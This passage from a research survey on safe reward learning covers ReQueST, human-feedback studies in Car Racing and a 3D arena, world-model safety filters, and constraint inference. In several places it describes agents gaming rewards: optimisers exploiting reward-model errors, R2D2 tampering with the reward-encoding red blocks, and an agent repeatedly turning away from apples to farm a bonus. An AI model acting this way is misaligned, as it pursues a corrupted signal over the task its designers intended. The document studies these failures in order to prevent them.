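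Two networks may also both give 0.5 because neither has learned anything about the step, in which case a label would be very useful. Worse, if every network in the ensemble confidently mistakes a second stairwell for a corridor, they agree and the score is close to zero. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes this weakness in reward models for language, where models trained on related data tend to share the errors that an optimiser then finds. It also cites Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that choosing questions by ensemble disagreement worked no better for language reward models than choosing them at random.

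**High predicted reward.** Another objective looks for trajectories that the reward model rates as highly as possible:

$$J_+(\tau) = \sum_{t} \hat r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

This can reveal that the second stairwell is unsafe. If all the networks give it a 0.95 probability of being good, a trajectory that stays there scores about 0.95 per step, so the search favours that trajectory. The person sees a video of the robot driving into a stairwell and labels it "unsafe".

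Leike and Reddy describe these queries as a way to find reward hacking. The agent will eventually choose its actions by searching for high predicted reward, so it is likely to pursue any behaviour that the reward model overrates. ReQueST runs the same kind of search beforehand on imagined behaviour, where mistakes have no real consequences. Each correction removes one overrated behaviour, and the next search may find another. However, a search that proceeds by small changes can miss some overrated behaviours, particularly if the agent later searches longer or in a different way.

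**Low predicted reward.** The opposite objective, $J_-(\tau) = -J_+(\tau)$, favours trajectories with the lowest predicted reward. Many of these are dangerous, and they give the model examples of unsafe states that would rarely appear in recordings of careful behaviour. The rest are false alarms. For example, if the model has learned to treat a dark doormat as a hole in the floor, the robot will take long detours round doormats, and people watching won't know why. A video of the robot crossing the doormat lets the person correct the mistake.

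**Novelty.** The last objective ignores the predictions and looks for trajectories unlike those in the set $\mathcal{D}$ that the person has already labelled:

$$J_n(\tau) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\tau' \in \mathcal{D}} e^{-d(\tau,\tau')}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two trajectories. An exact copy of a labelled trajectory contributes −1 to the sum and one at a distance of 3 contributes about −0.05, so the search moves away from trajectories that are already labelled. Novelty can expose an error that all the networks share and that involves no extreme predicted reward, such as predicting "neutral" for a wet floor. Researchers can also use novelty to choose among real recordings.

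Reddy and colleagues left out some of the objectives and found that the usefulness of each depended on the task and on how many labels they had already collected. They found no single best mixture, so a designer with a new task would probably have to start with all four.

Two recent methods for language models also generate outputs to expose errors in a reward model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes responses that one reward model scores highly while others disagree. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) generates poor responses that score well and good responses that score badly. Both methods rely on the design of the search to ensure that a response is probably bad (or good), whereas ReQueST asks a person. They therefore need less human labelling, but a mistaken assumption about quality goes directly into the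 training data.

### Composing a question or picking one

An agent could apply most of these objectives to recordings it already has, by scoring each one and showing the person the one with the highest score. Composing new trajectories takes much more computation. There are mathematical reasons to think the extra computation can be worthwhile, but also a reason to doubt that this method will find every danger.

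Suppose the robot is safe up to some point along a one-metre stretch of corridor and unsafe beyond it. An agent that asks about random positions needs about 100 labels to find that point to within a centimetre. An agent that chooses the positions can ask about the middle, rule out half of the stretch, and repeat. It needs seven questions, because seven halvings divide the metre into $2^7 = 128$ parts, each shorter than a centimetre. If there are plenty of recorded positions to choose from, it can do this without making up new ones.

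When a robot moves in two dimensions, as on a floor, composing queries can reduce the number of labels it needs. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, consider a straight boundary between safe and unsafe positions. Suppose all the recorded positions lie along a curve, and the boundary may separate any one of them from the rest. An agent that can ask only about those positions has to check them nearly one by one, so it needs a number of labels proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. An agent that can also ask about positions off the curve needs a number proportional only to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

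But the same paper shows that some dangers are hard to find even when the agent can choose its questions freely. If an open manhole occupies one of 100 positions along a corridor, each "safe" answer rules out only one position, and the agent may need 99 questions to find it. Composing questions helps to trace the edge of a known danger, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will quickly find a small, isolated one that earlier answers gave no hint of. These results also assume that every answer is correct, which is optimistic when the questions are about scenes that have never occurred.

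Eric Baum and Kevin Lang ran into this difficulty in 1992, when they used composed questions to train a neural network to recognise handwritten characters. According to Settles, many of the composed images showed no recognisable symbol, only hybrids with no natural meaning. *Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries* (2015) reports that, because labelling the hybrids seemed likely to be error-prone, Baum and Lang had people scan through images with a mouse and click on one at the boundary of what they could recognise. It also reports that three algorithms that received extra examples from the data set did better than the one that used people's answers. Baum and Lang suspected that people were not capable of finding this boundary, and many researchers concluded that composed questions were of no practical use.

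### Realism against information

ReQueST limits this problem by making unlikely trajectories pay a penalty. For each objective $J$, it looks for:

$$\tau^{*} = \arg\max_{\tau} \; \Big[ J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_{\phi}(\tau) \Big]$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search weighs realism. At $\lambda = 0$, the search optimizes only for information. At very high values, it produces trajectories like those in the recordings, whether or not the model can learn anything from them.

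Suppose ReQueST is comparing two candidates for an uncertainty query. In one, the robot balances diagonally over the top stair, which scores 0.37 for disagreement but has a log-probability of −5. In the other, it drives past the stairs at an unusual angle, which scores 0.10 and has a log-probability of −1. At $\lambda = 0.05$, the totals are 0.12 and 0.05, so the person sees the robot balancing. At $\lambda = 0.1$, they are −0.13 and 0, so the person sees it driving past. The choice switches at a $\lambda$ just below 0.07, which a designer has no obvious way to know beforehand.

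Settles notes that questions chosen by uncertainty or disagreement can also be about outliers, whose labels probably won't improve predictions about typical cases. A higher $\lambda$ guards against this too, since outliers have a low probability under the generative model. But accidents are also rare in most recordings, so a penalty on improbable trajectories pushes the search away from real accidents as well as meaningless pictures.

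Videos published by Reddy, Dragan and colleagues show the effect in Car Racing, a game viewed from above in which the player drives a small car over as much of the road as possible without touching the grass. With realistic settings, the trajectory that maximises predicted reward follows the road round a bend, while in the one that minimises it the car leaves the road as fast as it can. In the trajectory that maximises uncertainty, the car drives to the edge of the road and slows down. The edge is a sensible place to look for the boundary of "unsafe". When they tuned ReQueST for information instead of realism, all three trajectories became more extreme but were still recognisable.

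In the novelty query, the car stays still with realistic settings, perhaps because the recordings mostly show it moving. With informative settings, it heads for the white void beyond the edge of the map. A person could label the void "unsafe", but that would hardly improve the car's driving.

Reddy and colleagues varied $\lambda$ in their experiments and found that the best value differed between tasks. They set it to zero in a simple navigation task. However, a program answered the questions in these comparisons. A program returns a label for anything, while a person may hesitate over a meaningless picture, skip it or guess. The comparisons therefore leave out much of the difficulty that unrealistic queries would cause in practice, and the best $\lambda$ for people could well be higher.

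### Experiments on digits, navigation and driving

The documentation of the released code, *ReQueST*, confirms that a program labelled every query in all three of the original experiments. Using a program makes it easy to repeat an experiment many times, makes comparisons between methods cleaner, and avoids the difficulties that Baum and Lang met.

The clearest case is Reddy and colleagues' experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task involves no planning, so it tests the choice of questions on its own. But a program that has to name the digit in a composed image will label a cross between a 5 and a 7 just as it would a clear 5, so the experiment can't show whether people would cope with such images.

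The navigation experiment deals most directly with danger. An agent moves around a square and has to reach a goal region near the lower left corner while staying out of a trap near the upper right. It starts at the lower left, (0, 0), during training but at the upper right, (1, 1), in the test, so the trap then lies close to its path.

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with baselines adapted from earlier work, in which the evaluator labels trajectories that the agent has actually followed in the training environment. In one baseline, the agent follows random trajectories. In another, it tries to earn as much predicted reward as it can. They measured how often the finished agent reached the goal in the test (its success rate) and how often it entered the trap (its crash rate).

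ReQueST's reward model recognised all the unsafe states, although the agent had visited none of them during reward learning. The finished agent never entered the trap, while the baseline agents failed 75% of the time. Leike and Reddy explain that an agent trained from the lower left finds the goal almost at once and stops exploring, so it never comes across the trap. The baseline reward models had no labels from the upper right and wrongly extended the goal region into it.

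In Leike and Reddy's charts, ReQueST's crash rate fell from about 0.9 to almost zero as the number of queries grew, but its success rate fluctuated between about 0.6 and 0.8. So on many trips the agent avoided the trap without reaching the goal.

The test Reddy and colleagues built favours composed trajectories. The baselines could get judgements only on places the agent had been, and the agent had no reason to go near the trap. When training and test began from the same starting states, ReQueST had no advantage. The test still represents a real problem, since a delivery robot won't always start from the depot where it trained. But the 75% figure comes from a case where the training data contained nothing about the danger, so it doesn't mean that methods based on real trajectories miss three-quarters of dangers in general.

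The navigation task was also easier than the general description of ReQueST suggests. The researchers wrote the dynamics model by hand, so the simulator made no mistakes. Each query covered a single step, and with $\lambda$ at zero, ReQueST could place the agent anywhere in the square. The result shows that a reward model can learn where a trap is from imagined visits when the simulator is accurate. It is weak evidence about whether this works when the simulator has to learn from recordings what the area around the trap is like.

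Car Racing tests that harder case, because the agent sees only images and ReQueST has to learn the dynamics. The final agent's total score under the game's true reward was nearly 1,700 with ReQueST and below 1,000 with the baselines. However, an unsafe state in this game is a patch of grass that the car can drive back off, so an agent can score highly even if it takes a number of unsafe steps.

Even the evaluator was imperfect here, because a program can't read the true reward of an imagined frame that the game never produced. Kazantzidis and colleagues describe the usual substitute as a reward model trained on a large number of expert and random demonstrations. The labels are then the reward model's predictions about frames that another model generated, and they are least trustworthy for the strange frames that ReQueST tends to produce when $\lambda$ is low.

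### Car Racing with a person

People have since answered imagined queries themselves. In *Avoiding Unsafe States in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues had them do so in a 3D environment the team built. Kazantzidis and colleagues rebuilt ReQueST for a new run of Car Racing, had a person label the frames, and measured how long everything took.

Waiting took up most of the time, because the computer needed 3 minutes and 14 seconds to compose each 50-step trajectory. The best ReQueST model used 3,675 labels from 75 trajectories, which took about 102 minutes of labelling and 242 minutes of waiting. A faster computer would shorten the wait, but Kazantzidis and colleagues expect harder tasks to need longer searches.

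They propose having the person drive the car inside the learned simulator instead, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. Ten imagined drives took five minutes in total. With the same three kinds of label, the best model trained on these drives needed 2,205 labels, or about an hour of work. It also earned a higher average score than ReQueST, although the evidence for a real difference was weak ($p = 0.06$). The two cars spent about the same share of their time on the grass.

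The drives were also more varied than ReQueST's trajectories, with an average diversity score of 25.6 against 14.4. This is surprising because ReQueST has a separate objective for novelty. Apparently, a person who knows the game can think of more useful things to try in five minutes than the optimiser finds in four hours.

The comparison is less one-sided for safety. ReQueST composed trajectories in a few regions that the person's drives never reached. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that these are probably rare situations which the agent doesn't need to prioritise, but many accidents happen in rare situations. A person can stage only the dangers that occur to them. Someone who has never noticed a second stairwell won't drive the robot into it, whereas a search for high predicted reward may end up there. Kazantzidis and colleagues also mention combining the two approaches by adding a few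 rounds of composed queries after the person's drives, which seems the better choice when a missed danger would have serious consequences.

Learned simulators sometimes produce what Kazantzidis and colleagues call hallucinations, such as objects that would never appear in the real game, so the labelling screen had a button to skip a query. In another part of the study, two people compared 600 pairs of clips from the simulator, and both skipped 172 pairs because of hallucinations, ambiguity or other problems. These clips came from a person's drives. Trajectories that an optimiser has pushed towards unusual states could well be harder to interpret.

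Mistaken answers can also do serious damage. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested the version of the method that learns from comparisons by deliberately corrupting some answers about pairs that included an unsafe clip. Performance broke down once more than about 15% of those answers were wrong, a weakness that tests with an error-free evaluator would not reveal.

### Who falls down the stairs first

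ReQueST visits no unsafe states while it learns the reward, but it needs a simulator trained beforehand. Leike and Reddy suggest training this simulator, a dynamics model, on random trajectories or on safe demonstrations by an expert. A delivery robot that collects random trajectories will eventually fall down the stairs, which is the kind of accident ReQueST is supposed to prevent.

Reddy and colleagues reply that the accidents from collecting the recordings are spread over many tasks. The dynamics model contains nothing about rewards, so an engineer can train it once and reuse it for every new task and user in the same environment. If collecting the recordings causes 20 falls and the model is then used for 50 tasks, that is 0.4 falls per task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has new accidents while training on each new reward function. In Car Racing, Kazantzidis and colleagues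 found that a standard algorithm with access to the true reward spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

This is a good answer when accidents are tolerable and only their number matters, but it doesn't help when even one accident is unacceptable. A fall that injures someone at the bottom of the stairs is just as serious even if the recording will be useful for 50 tasks.

Safe demonstrations avoid the accident, but they also leave the simulator with no examples of it. The dynamics model may then predict that a robot going over the edge will glide across the stairwell as if it were floor. The person sees a harmless-looking film and may label it "good", which would be a sound judgement of an event that could never happen. This mistake is particularly hard to catch because the networks' outputs can agree with each other and with the person's labels, and none of the four objectives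 checks the simulator against the real building.

Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend that the recordings include past failures and controlled, staged ones, such as a vehicle rolling gently into a foam barrier or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain. For dangers that nobody can stage, such as a drop from a cliff, they treat the area near the edge as unsafe, so the recordings only need to show the approach. To train their simulator, they played 600 episodes of Car Racing, mostly driving safely but sometimes leaving the road on purpose.

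They also tested how much the simulator's quality mattered, using their methods based on comparisons. With 25 recorded episodes instead of 600, the simulator could barely reproduce a bend, yet the car still drove fairly well. With 10, it could manage only trivial driving. A rough simulator may therefore be enough to teach an agent to stay on a road, where almost every frame shows the same contrast between grey tarmac and green grass. The simulator would have far fewer examples to learn from for a stairwell that appears in only a handful of recordings.

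## Collecting the data from real people

The Car Racing studies needed only one or two people. For their 3D experiment, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) hired more than 20 contractors through a crowd-work platform. The contractors supplied all the human data that ReQueST needs, both the recordings that train the simulator and the judgements of imagined behaviour. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* reports how many hours they worked and how many accidents they had.

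### Apples, a cliff and two red blocks

The agent walks around an arena and sees it through a first-person camera. Its task is to eat three apples by moving close to them. Two are in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. An episode lasts at most 900 steps, or about 15 seconds.

In the cliff-edge version, the arena has no walls, and the episode ends if the agent falls off. The dangerous-blocks version represents an agent that can tamper with its own reward signal. The arena contains two red blocks, and the distance between them encodes the reward that the environment sends. An agent that pushes them apart gets a high reward without eating anything, so touching a block counts as unsafe. Both versions come in three sizes, and the dangers are closer to the apples in the smaller arenas.

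The contractors began by exploring the arena. Their instructions were to go everywhere, look at everything from many angles and, above all, not fall off or touch the blocks. They were not supposed to head for the apples every time, because the dynamics model had to learn what happens throughout the arena. The model learned to predict the next camera images, each 96 by 72 pixels, from the earlier images and the agent's actions. Training penalised errors many steps ahead, which kept the predicted videos coherent long enough for a person to judge them.

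### Drawing a reward

A reward sketch is a curve that a person draws with the mouse under a video. The height of the curve at each moment is the reward the agent should get then. Contractors sketched clips of 50 steps. They drew 0 when no apple was in view, 2.5 for a distant apple and up to 10 for a very close one. They drew −10 as soon as the agent came too close to the edge or a block, even with an apple beside it, and were told never to use heights between 0 and −10.

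A sketch therefore contains both kinds of comment. Heights above zero are about optimality, and −10 is a safety comment that overrides them. A designer could separate the two afterwards, because a negative height always means danger. But the contractors didn't decide how bad danger was, since the instructions fixed it at −10, the same magnitude as the +10 for being next to an apple.

In the first round, contractors sketched 500 clips of random imagined behaviour, and these sketches were used to train an initial reward model. For the second, the computer searched for clips with the highest and lowest predicted reward, using two of ReQueST's four query objectives, and a contractor sketched 100 of each.

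These sketches reward being near an apple, and an apple disappears once the agent eats it, so the best policy is to stand beside one forever. To counter this, Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus of +100 whenever the predicted reward reaches 0.7 and then drops to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. The reward drops this way when the agent eats an apple, but also when it walks up to one and turns sharply away, and the agent sometimes did the latter repeatedly to collect the bonus. The reward model received only one image at a time, so it couldn't distinguish an eaten apple from one that was out of view.

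### Hours and accidents

Most of the human work went into the simulator:

| Data | Amount | Contractors | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration | 15,000 trajectories | 20 | 160 hours |
| First round of sketches | 500 | 1 | 8 hours |
| Second round of sketches | 200 | 1 | 2 hours |

Judgements about reward and danger took only 6% of the 170 hours, so asking better questions could save very little time. Reusing the simulator for another task would save nearly all of the 170 hours.

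The 10 hours of sketching may be an underestimate. Rahtz and colleagues also say that each sketch took about 90 seconds, so 700 would take 17.5 hours. To repair faulty sketches, they trained a small reward model, looked at the sketches it fitted worst, corrected those with errors and repeated this until they found no more problems.

In the cliff-edge arenas, ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than R2D2, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that received the true reward. Even in the best case, R2D2 fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. All the falls during ReQueST's training happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. The researchers admit they hadn't tried very hard to prevent these, and expect rewarding contractors for care would bring the number close to zero.

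ReQueST was safer than R2D2 but worse at the task. Its finished agent ate 2 of the 3 apples on average, while R2D2 ate all 3. An agent that moved at random ate 1 and fell off in about half its episodes.

ReQueST's count of training accidents also leaves out any falls that happened while the reward model was being tuned. Rahtz and colleagues chose the model's settings by running agents in the actual arena and seeing which did best. They acknowledge that this wouldn't be possible in the real world. R2D2's total leaves out its tuning runs too.

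In the dangerous-blocks arenas, R2D2 pushed the blocks as far apart as it could and hardly did the task. ReQueST's agent was the only one that could do the task, though it had more accidents than in the cliff-edge arenas. R2D2 had a built-in disadvantage because its reward depended on the blocks, while ReQueST's came from a model of people's sketches, which the agent couldn't change by moving anything in the arena.

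### Why three labels did poorly

Rahtz and colleagues also tried the original labels, "good", "neutral" and "unsafe", instead of sketches. The agent trained on these labels barely managed to eat one apple. "Good" applied only at the moment of eating, which only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed. The reward model had to learn the whole task from those examples, whereas a sketch provides information about the task whenever an apple is in view.

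The same three labels worked in Car Racing, where "good" meant reaching new road, which the car did all the time. The problem with the apples was probably that the labelled event rarely occurred. The labels might have done much better if "good" had meant getting closer to an apple, a hint that the sketching instructions already included.

The agent's performance levelled off at roughly 250 sketches. Rahtz and colleagues don't directly explain why, but their analysis of the agent's failures points to the simulator. Apples flickered in and out of existence, and long generated sequences sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. Contractors can't consistently judge the distance to a blurred apple, so extra sketches of equally blurred clips would contain the same errors. Even a simulator trained on 100,000 trajectories had these faults, so the researchers suspected its design more than the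 amount of data. Video generation has improved greatly since 2022, so a modern simulator might well make further sketches useful.

### Can people explore safely enough?

Twenty people could share the exploration because anyone can walk around a virtual arena. By contrast, Rahtz and colleagues point out that only a few experts can fly a helicopter safely, and that a simulator of aerobatics would need recordings of the manoeuvres themselves. The work in the arena was dull, and some contractors stood idle or walked in straight lines, so the researchers had to check the recordings for variety.

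To find out whether the simulator needs recordings of accidents, Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory that contained an unsafe state, retrained the simulator and collected new sketches of its videos. The resulting agent was about as safe as the original. This is probably because contractors drew −10 when the agent was merely close to the edge, so the simulator didn't have to show it falling.

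Experiments with newer dynamics models, which robotics researchers usually call world models, give less reassuring results. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained one for a simple car on data that left out what happens inside one of two danger zones. When the model simulated the car entering that zone, it predicted that the car would jump instantly to a safe place.

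The same researchers had a simulated robot arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. It failed 41% of the time on its own. They then added a safety filter, a program that replaces an action when the world model predicts trouble:

| World model's training data | Filter treats uncertainty as danger | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | Yes | 28% | 1% |
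| Successes and failures | No | 30% | 1% |
| Successes and failures | Yes | 20% | 8% |

Recorded failures helped, and so did making the filter stricter where the model's predictions were uncertain. With both, the arm failed less often than the one trained on successes alone, but it left more attempts unfinished, so its success rate was about the same (72% against 71%).

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether safe data is enough. The model in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) produced realistic failures after fine-tuning on successful demonstrations alone, though it had already learned from other data, perhaps including failures. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) found that when the robot's actions were noisy, its model could predict successes that wouldn't happen. Training on noisy recordings reduced the problem.

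Staging harmless failures for the recordings, as Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend, is also practical with real robots. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They made 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 showed random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 spills. People then labelled the visible failures. With the resulting filter, a poorly trained robot spilled Skittles in 4 of 15 runs, down from 11 of 15 without it.

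### When danger gives no warning

ReQueST also relies on what Rahtz and colleagues call near-unsafe states, where nothing bad has happened yet but a person can see that the agent is close to danger, such as a step away from the edge. Some dangers have no such states. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost the instant its gripper opens.

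Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording dropped plastic cups instead, or hoping that the agent stays close enough to well-rewarded behaviour, such as carrying the cup with the gripper closed. They concede that the second approach fails when the danger is on the way to the goal, as the red blocks often were.

Nakamura and colleagues' method makes the person's job easier because people label only failures that have already happened. The computer then works backwards through the world model to find states from which no action can prevent a failure. In a simulated test, two blocks had fallen over by step 28, but the method classified the situation as unsafe from step 14, when they began to tip. With suitable recordings of dropped cups, it could in principle learn to reject opening the gripper, even though the cup still looks safe at that moment.

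This works only if the robot's sensors can detect signs of danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and keep the wax below 72°C. With a world model that learned from ordinary camera images, the safety filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan every time. In another task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might be full of rice or empty. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20%. A person labelling imagined videos from the same camera couldn't see the heat or the rice either.

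Kim and colleagues found partial remedies. They trained a model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones, which let the robot lift the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera, though often earlier than necessary. For the bottle, they lowered the predicted risk at which the robot had to stop. Full bottles then spilled in only 14% of trials, but the camera-only robot also avoided most harmless movements, completing the pour with an empty bottle 18% of the time, compared with 60% for a robot that also had a touch sensor.

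### What people do with newer simulators

Better video models allow a person to describe a danger once, without labelling examples of it. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) has the user write a sentence such as "the coffee beans spill". The method then adjusts the random noise from which the video model generates a future until the video shows that event. A penalty keeps the noise typical so that the video stays plausible, much as ReQueST penalises unlikely trajectories. A video-understanding model detects whether the event has happened. The method raised the share of failures detected from 54% to 94%, and a robot that used the results to choose its actions succeeded 71% of the time instead of 39%. Like the imagined drives in Car Racing, though, it covers only dangers that the person thinks of.

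People can also check the simulator. *WorldPhy* (2026) had four annotators with robotics experience rate about 2,000 generated robot videos on whether they obeyed physics and followed instructions. It used their more than 12,000 ratings to train a model to detect physical errors. Although the annotators weren't judging safety, similar ratings could reveal physical errors, such as a delivery robot gliding across a stairwell, before anyone labels the video "good".

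### Inferring danger from what experts avoid

All these methods need someone to judge or describe what is dangerous. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, instead try to infer this from recordings of an expert doing the task safely. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, assumes that the agent knows the task reward but not the constraint, a rule about which states and actions are forbidden.

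Suppose the delivery robot's owner always drives it the long way round, for a return of 2. The robot has the reward values for steps and deliveries, and its simulator predicts a return of 5.2 for the short route. If the owner is trying to maximise the same reward, something on the short route must be forbidden.

Counterfactual KKT first trains a dynamics model on the expert's steps. It then takes a stretch of $H$ steps from a demonstration, changes the actions at random and imagines the result. It compares this with the imagined result of the expert's own actions, marked with a tilde:

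$$\hat A = \Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r(s_h,a_h) + \gamma^H \hat V(s_H)\Big] - \Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r(\tilde s_h,\tilde a_h) + \gamma^H \hat V(\tilde s_H)\Big]$$

Here $\hat V$ estimates the reward the expert would earn from the last state onward. If $\hat A$ is positive, the method treats the imagined behaviour as forbidden and trains a neural network to recognise it. For the short route, $\hat A$ is $5.2 - 2 = 3.2$.

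Zhang and colleagues prove that this inference is valid if the expert is optimal and the dynamics and values are exact. If the altered actions broke no rule, the expert could have taken them, continued in the best permitted way and earned more. This contradicts the assumption that the expert already earned as much as the rules allow.

The proof shows that at least one step breaks a rule, but not which one. The method raises the average danger score of the stretch, so it may also raise the score of the harmless corridor before the stairwell.

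A second source of evidence is the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best solution to a problem with constraints. The expert must obey every constraint, and a constraint can influence the expert only where they are at its limit. Wherever a small change would earn more reward, including its effect on later states, the constraint must exactly offset the gain. For example, an expert who always drives at exactly the same speed, even though going faster would earn more reward, is probably obeying a speed limit. Training penalises the network when its constraint and the demonstrations don't satisfy these conditions.

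Neither source works well alone. With only the imagined behaviour, the network rejected every step in the test data. A simulated running robot that used this network never broke the rule but made little progress at its task, with a return of −3, compared with 2,338 when the network used both sources. With only the KKT conditions, the network allowed too much in four of five tasks.

### How well the inference works

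Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in four mazes with hidden forbidden areas. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true areas, where 1 is a perfect match. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, the main competing method. ICSDICE also learned from 7,000 steps of worse behaviour that might break the rules. A planner using Counterfactual KKT's maps spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% using ICSDICE's maps. Even with the true map, the planner spent up to 6% of its time there because it clipped corners.

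In five simulated walking and running tasks, Counterfactual KKT reduced the number of steps that broke the rule by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. The largest improvement was in a task where a four-legged robot was rewarded for moving faster but had to obey a speed limit. The robot broke the limit on about 3 steps in 1,000 with Counterfactual KKT, compared with 88 with ICSDICE, and its return fell from 1,257 to 1,130.

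The constraint network learned only from safe data in these five tasks, but Zhang and colleagues trained the robots' policies partly on a benchmark dataset of worse behaviour. They first removed the steps that the network classified as forbidden. They report no human demonstrators, and the expert in the mazes was a route-planning program.

An expert's choice of route is an optimality comment, which doesn't normally reveal danger. Counterfactual KKT can extract a safety comment from it because the known reward shows what the expert gave up. This inference can fail because people are often not optimal. If the owner takes the long route out of habit, or because they like to pass reception, the robot will infer a danger that doesn't exist. Rahtz and colleagues' contractors would be particularly misleading experts, since they were told to wander around and often leave the apples alone.

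The need for a known reward function is harder to avoid when only a human knows the reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network's approximation, the robots broke the rules about two to six times as often. The results improved when the network also learned how the true reward changes with small changes in state or action, but that information comes from the true reward function.

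Better demonstrations could reduce the other weakness. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) looks for the demonstrations that would be most informative about the constraint, and tests the method on a real robot arm. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) infers the constraints that several experts share while allowing each expert different goals. If one owner wants speed and another likes to pass reception, but both avoid the stairwell, a shared constraint is a more likely explanation than one person's habit.

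## Learning a separate safety cost from safe and unsafe labels

The owner of the delivery robot can write the task reward in one line, but a rule that covers everything dangerous the robot might do is much harder to write. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) give the example of a self-driving car. Its reward can depend on how quickly it arrives, but its cost function would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and the movements of other road users. They therefore keep the written reward and learn only the cost, from feedback about safety.

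A separate cost function can also be reused. One that recognises stairwells is still useful if the robot switches from parcels to post, or if a new model replaces the robot. Keeping the cost separate also avoids having to decide how many deliveries a fall is worth, although someone must still set a limit on the total cost. Chirra and colleagues assume that the designer knows this limit.

### From segments to steps

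In Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), the agent runs its current policy for a batch of trajectories, an evaluator labels some of them, and a neural network learns from the labels to predict which steps are unsafe. A standard algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, then improves the policy using the written reward and the learned cost, and the cycle repeats. Unlike in ReQueST, the evaluator labels things the agent has actually done, so RLSF is suited to simulators and settings where accidents are tolerable.

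The evaluator watches a whole trajectory, then labels consecutive segments of it as safe or unsafe. A segment is unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule because they expected less consistent answers if people had to count the unsafe steps or use their own judgement. Longer segments need fewer labels. A 1,000-step trajectory needs 1,000 labels if each segment is a single step and only one if the segment is the whole trajectory, but that one label doesn't show which steps were unsafe.

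Let $p(s,a)$ be the network's estimate of the probability that a step is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so:

$$p(\text{segment safe}) = \prod_{t=i}^{j} p(s_t,a_t)$$

The obvious way to train the network, making the evaluator's labels as probable as possible, fails on long segments. The loss is $-\ln \prod p$ for a safe segment and $-\ln(1 - \prod p)$ for an unsafe one. Suppose an untrained network assigns each of 50 steps a 90% probability of being safe. The product is $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$, so the network already assigns the segment a 99.5% probability of being unsafe. If the evaluator labels it unsafe, the loss is only 0.005 and training barely changes the network, even though it hasn't identified a single dangerous step. Over 500 steps the product is about $10^{-23}$. If the network instead assigns every step a probability of being safe that is close to 1, an unsafe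 label produces a very large loss. When Chirra and colleagues tried this method, the gradients used for training quickly vanished or exploded.

RLSF replaces $1 - \prod p$ with $\prod (1-p)$. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so each step now has its own term:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{safe segments}} \sum_t \ln p(s_t,a_t) \; - \sum_{\text{unsafe segments}} \sum_t \ln\big(1 - p(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

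In effect, every step gets its segment's label, and the network solves an ordinary classification problem. This surrogate loss is never smaller than the original one. If the steps are independent, $1 - \prod p$ is the probability that at least one step is unsafe, and $\prod(1-p)$ is the probability that all of them are, which can't be higher. For two steps, each with a 0.9 probability of being safe, the values are 0.19 and 0.01. Reducing the surrogate loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the original loss.

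The surrogate treats every step of an unsafe segment as unsafe, although some of those steps are usually harmless. The method therefore relies on harmless steps also appearing in safe segments often enough for it to learn that they are safe.

### Harmless steps with a bad record

Suppose a step appears $n_g$ times in safe segments and $n_b$ times in unsafe ones. Setting the derivative of the surrogate loss to zero gives the best prediction for that step:

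$$p^*(s,a) = \frac{n_g}{n_g + n_b}$$

RLSF assigns the step a cost of 1 if this score is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the robot's owner labels whole trips. In 50 trips, the robot goes down a corridor and past the stairwell, and the owner labels them all unsafe. In 30 others, it goes down the same corridor but turns off before the stairwell, and the owner labels them safe. The stairwell correctly scores 0. The corridor scores $30/80 = 0.375$, so RLSF also marks it unsafe and gives it the same cost as the stairwell.

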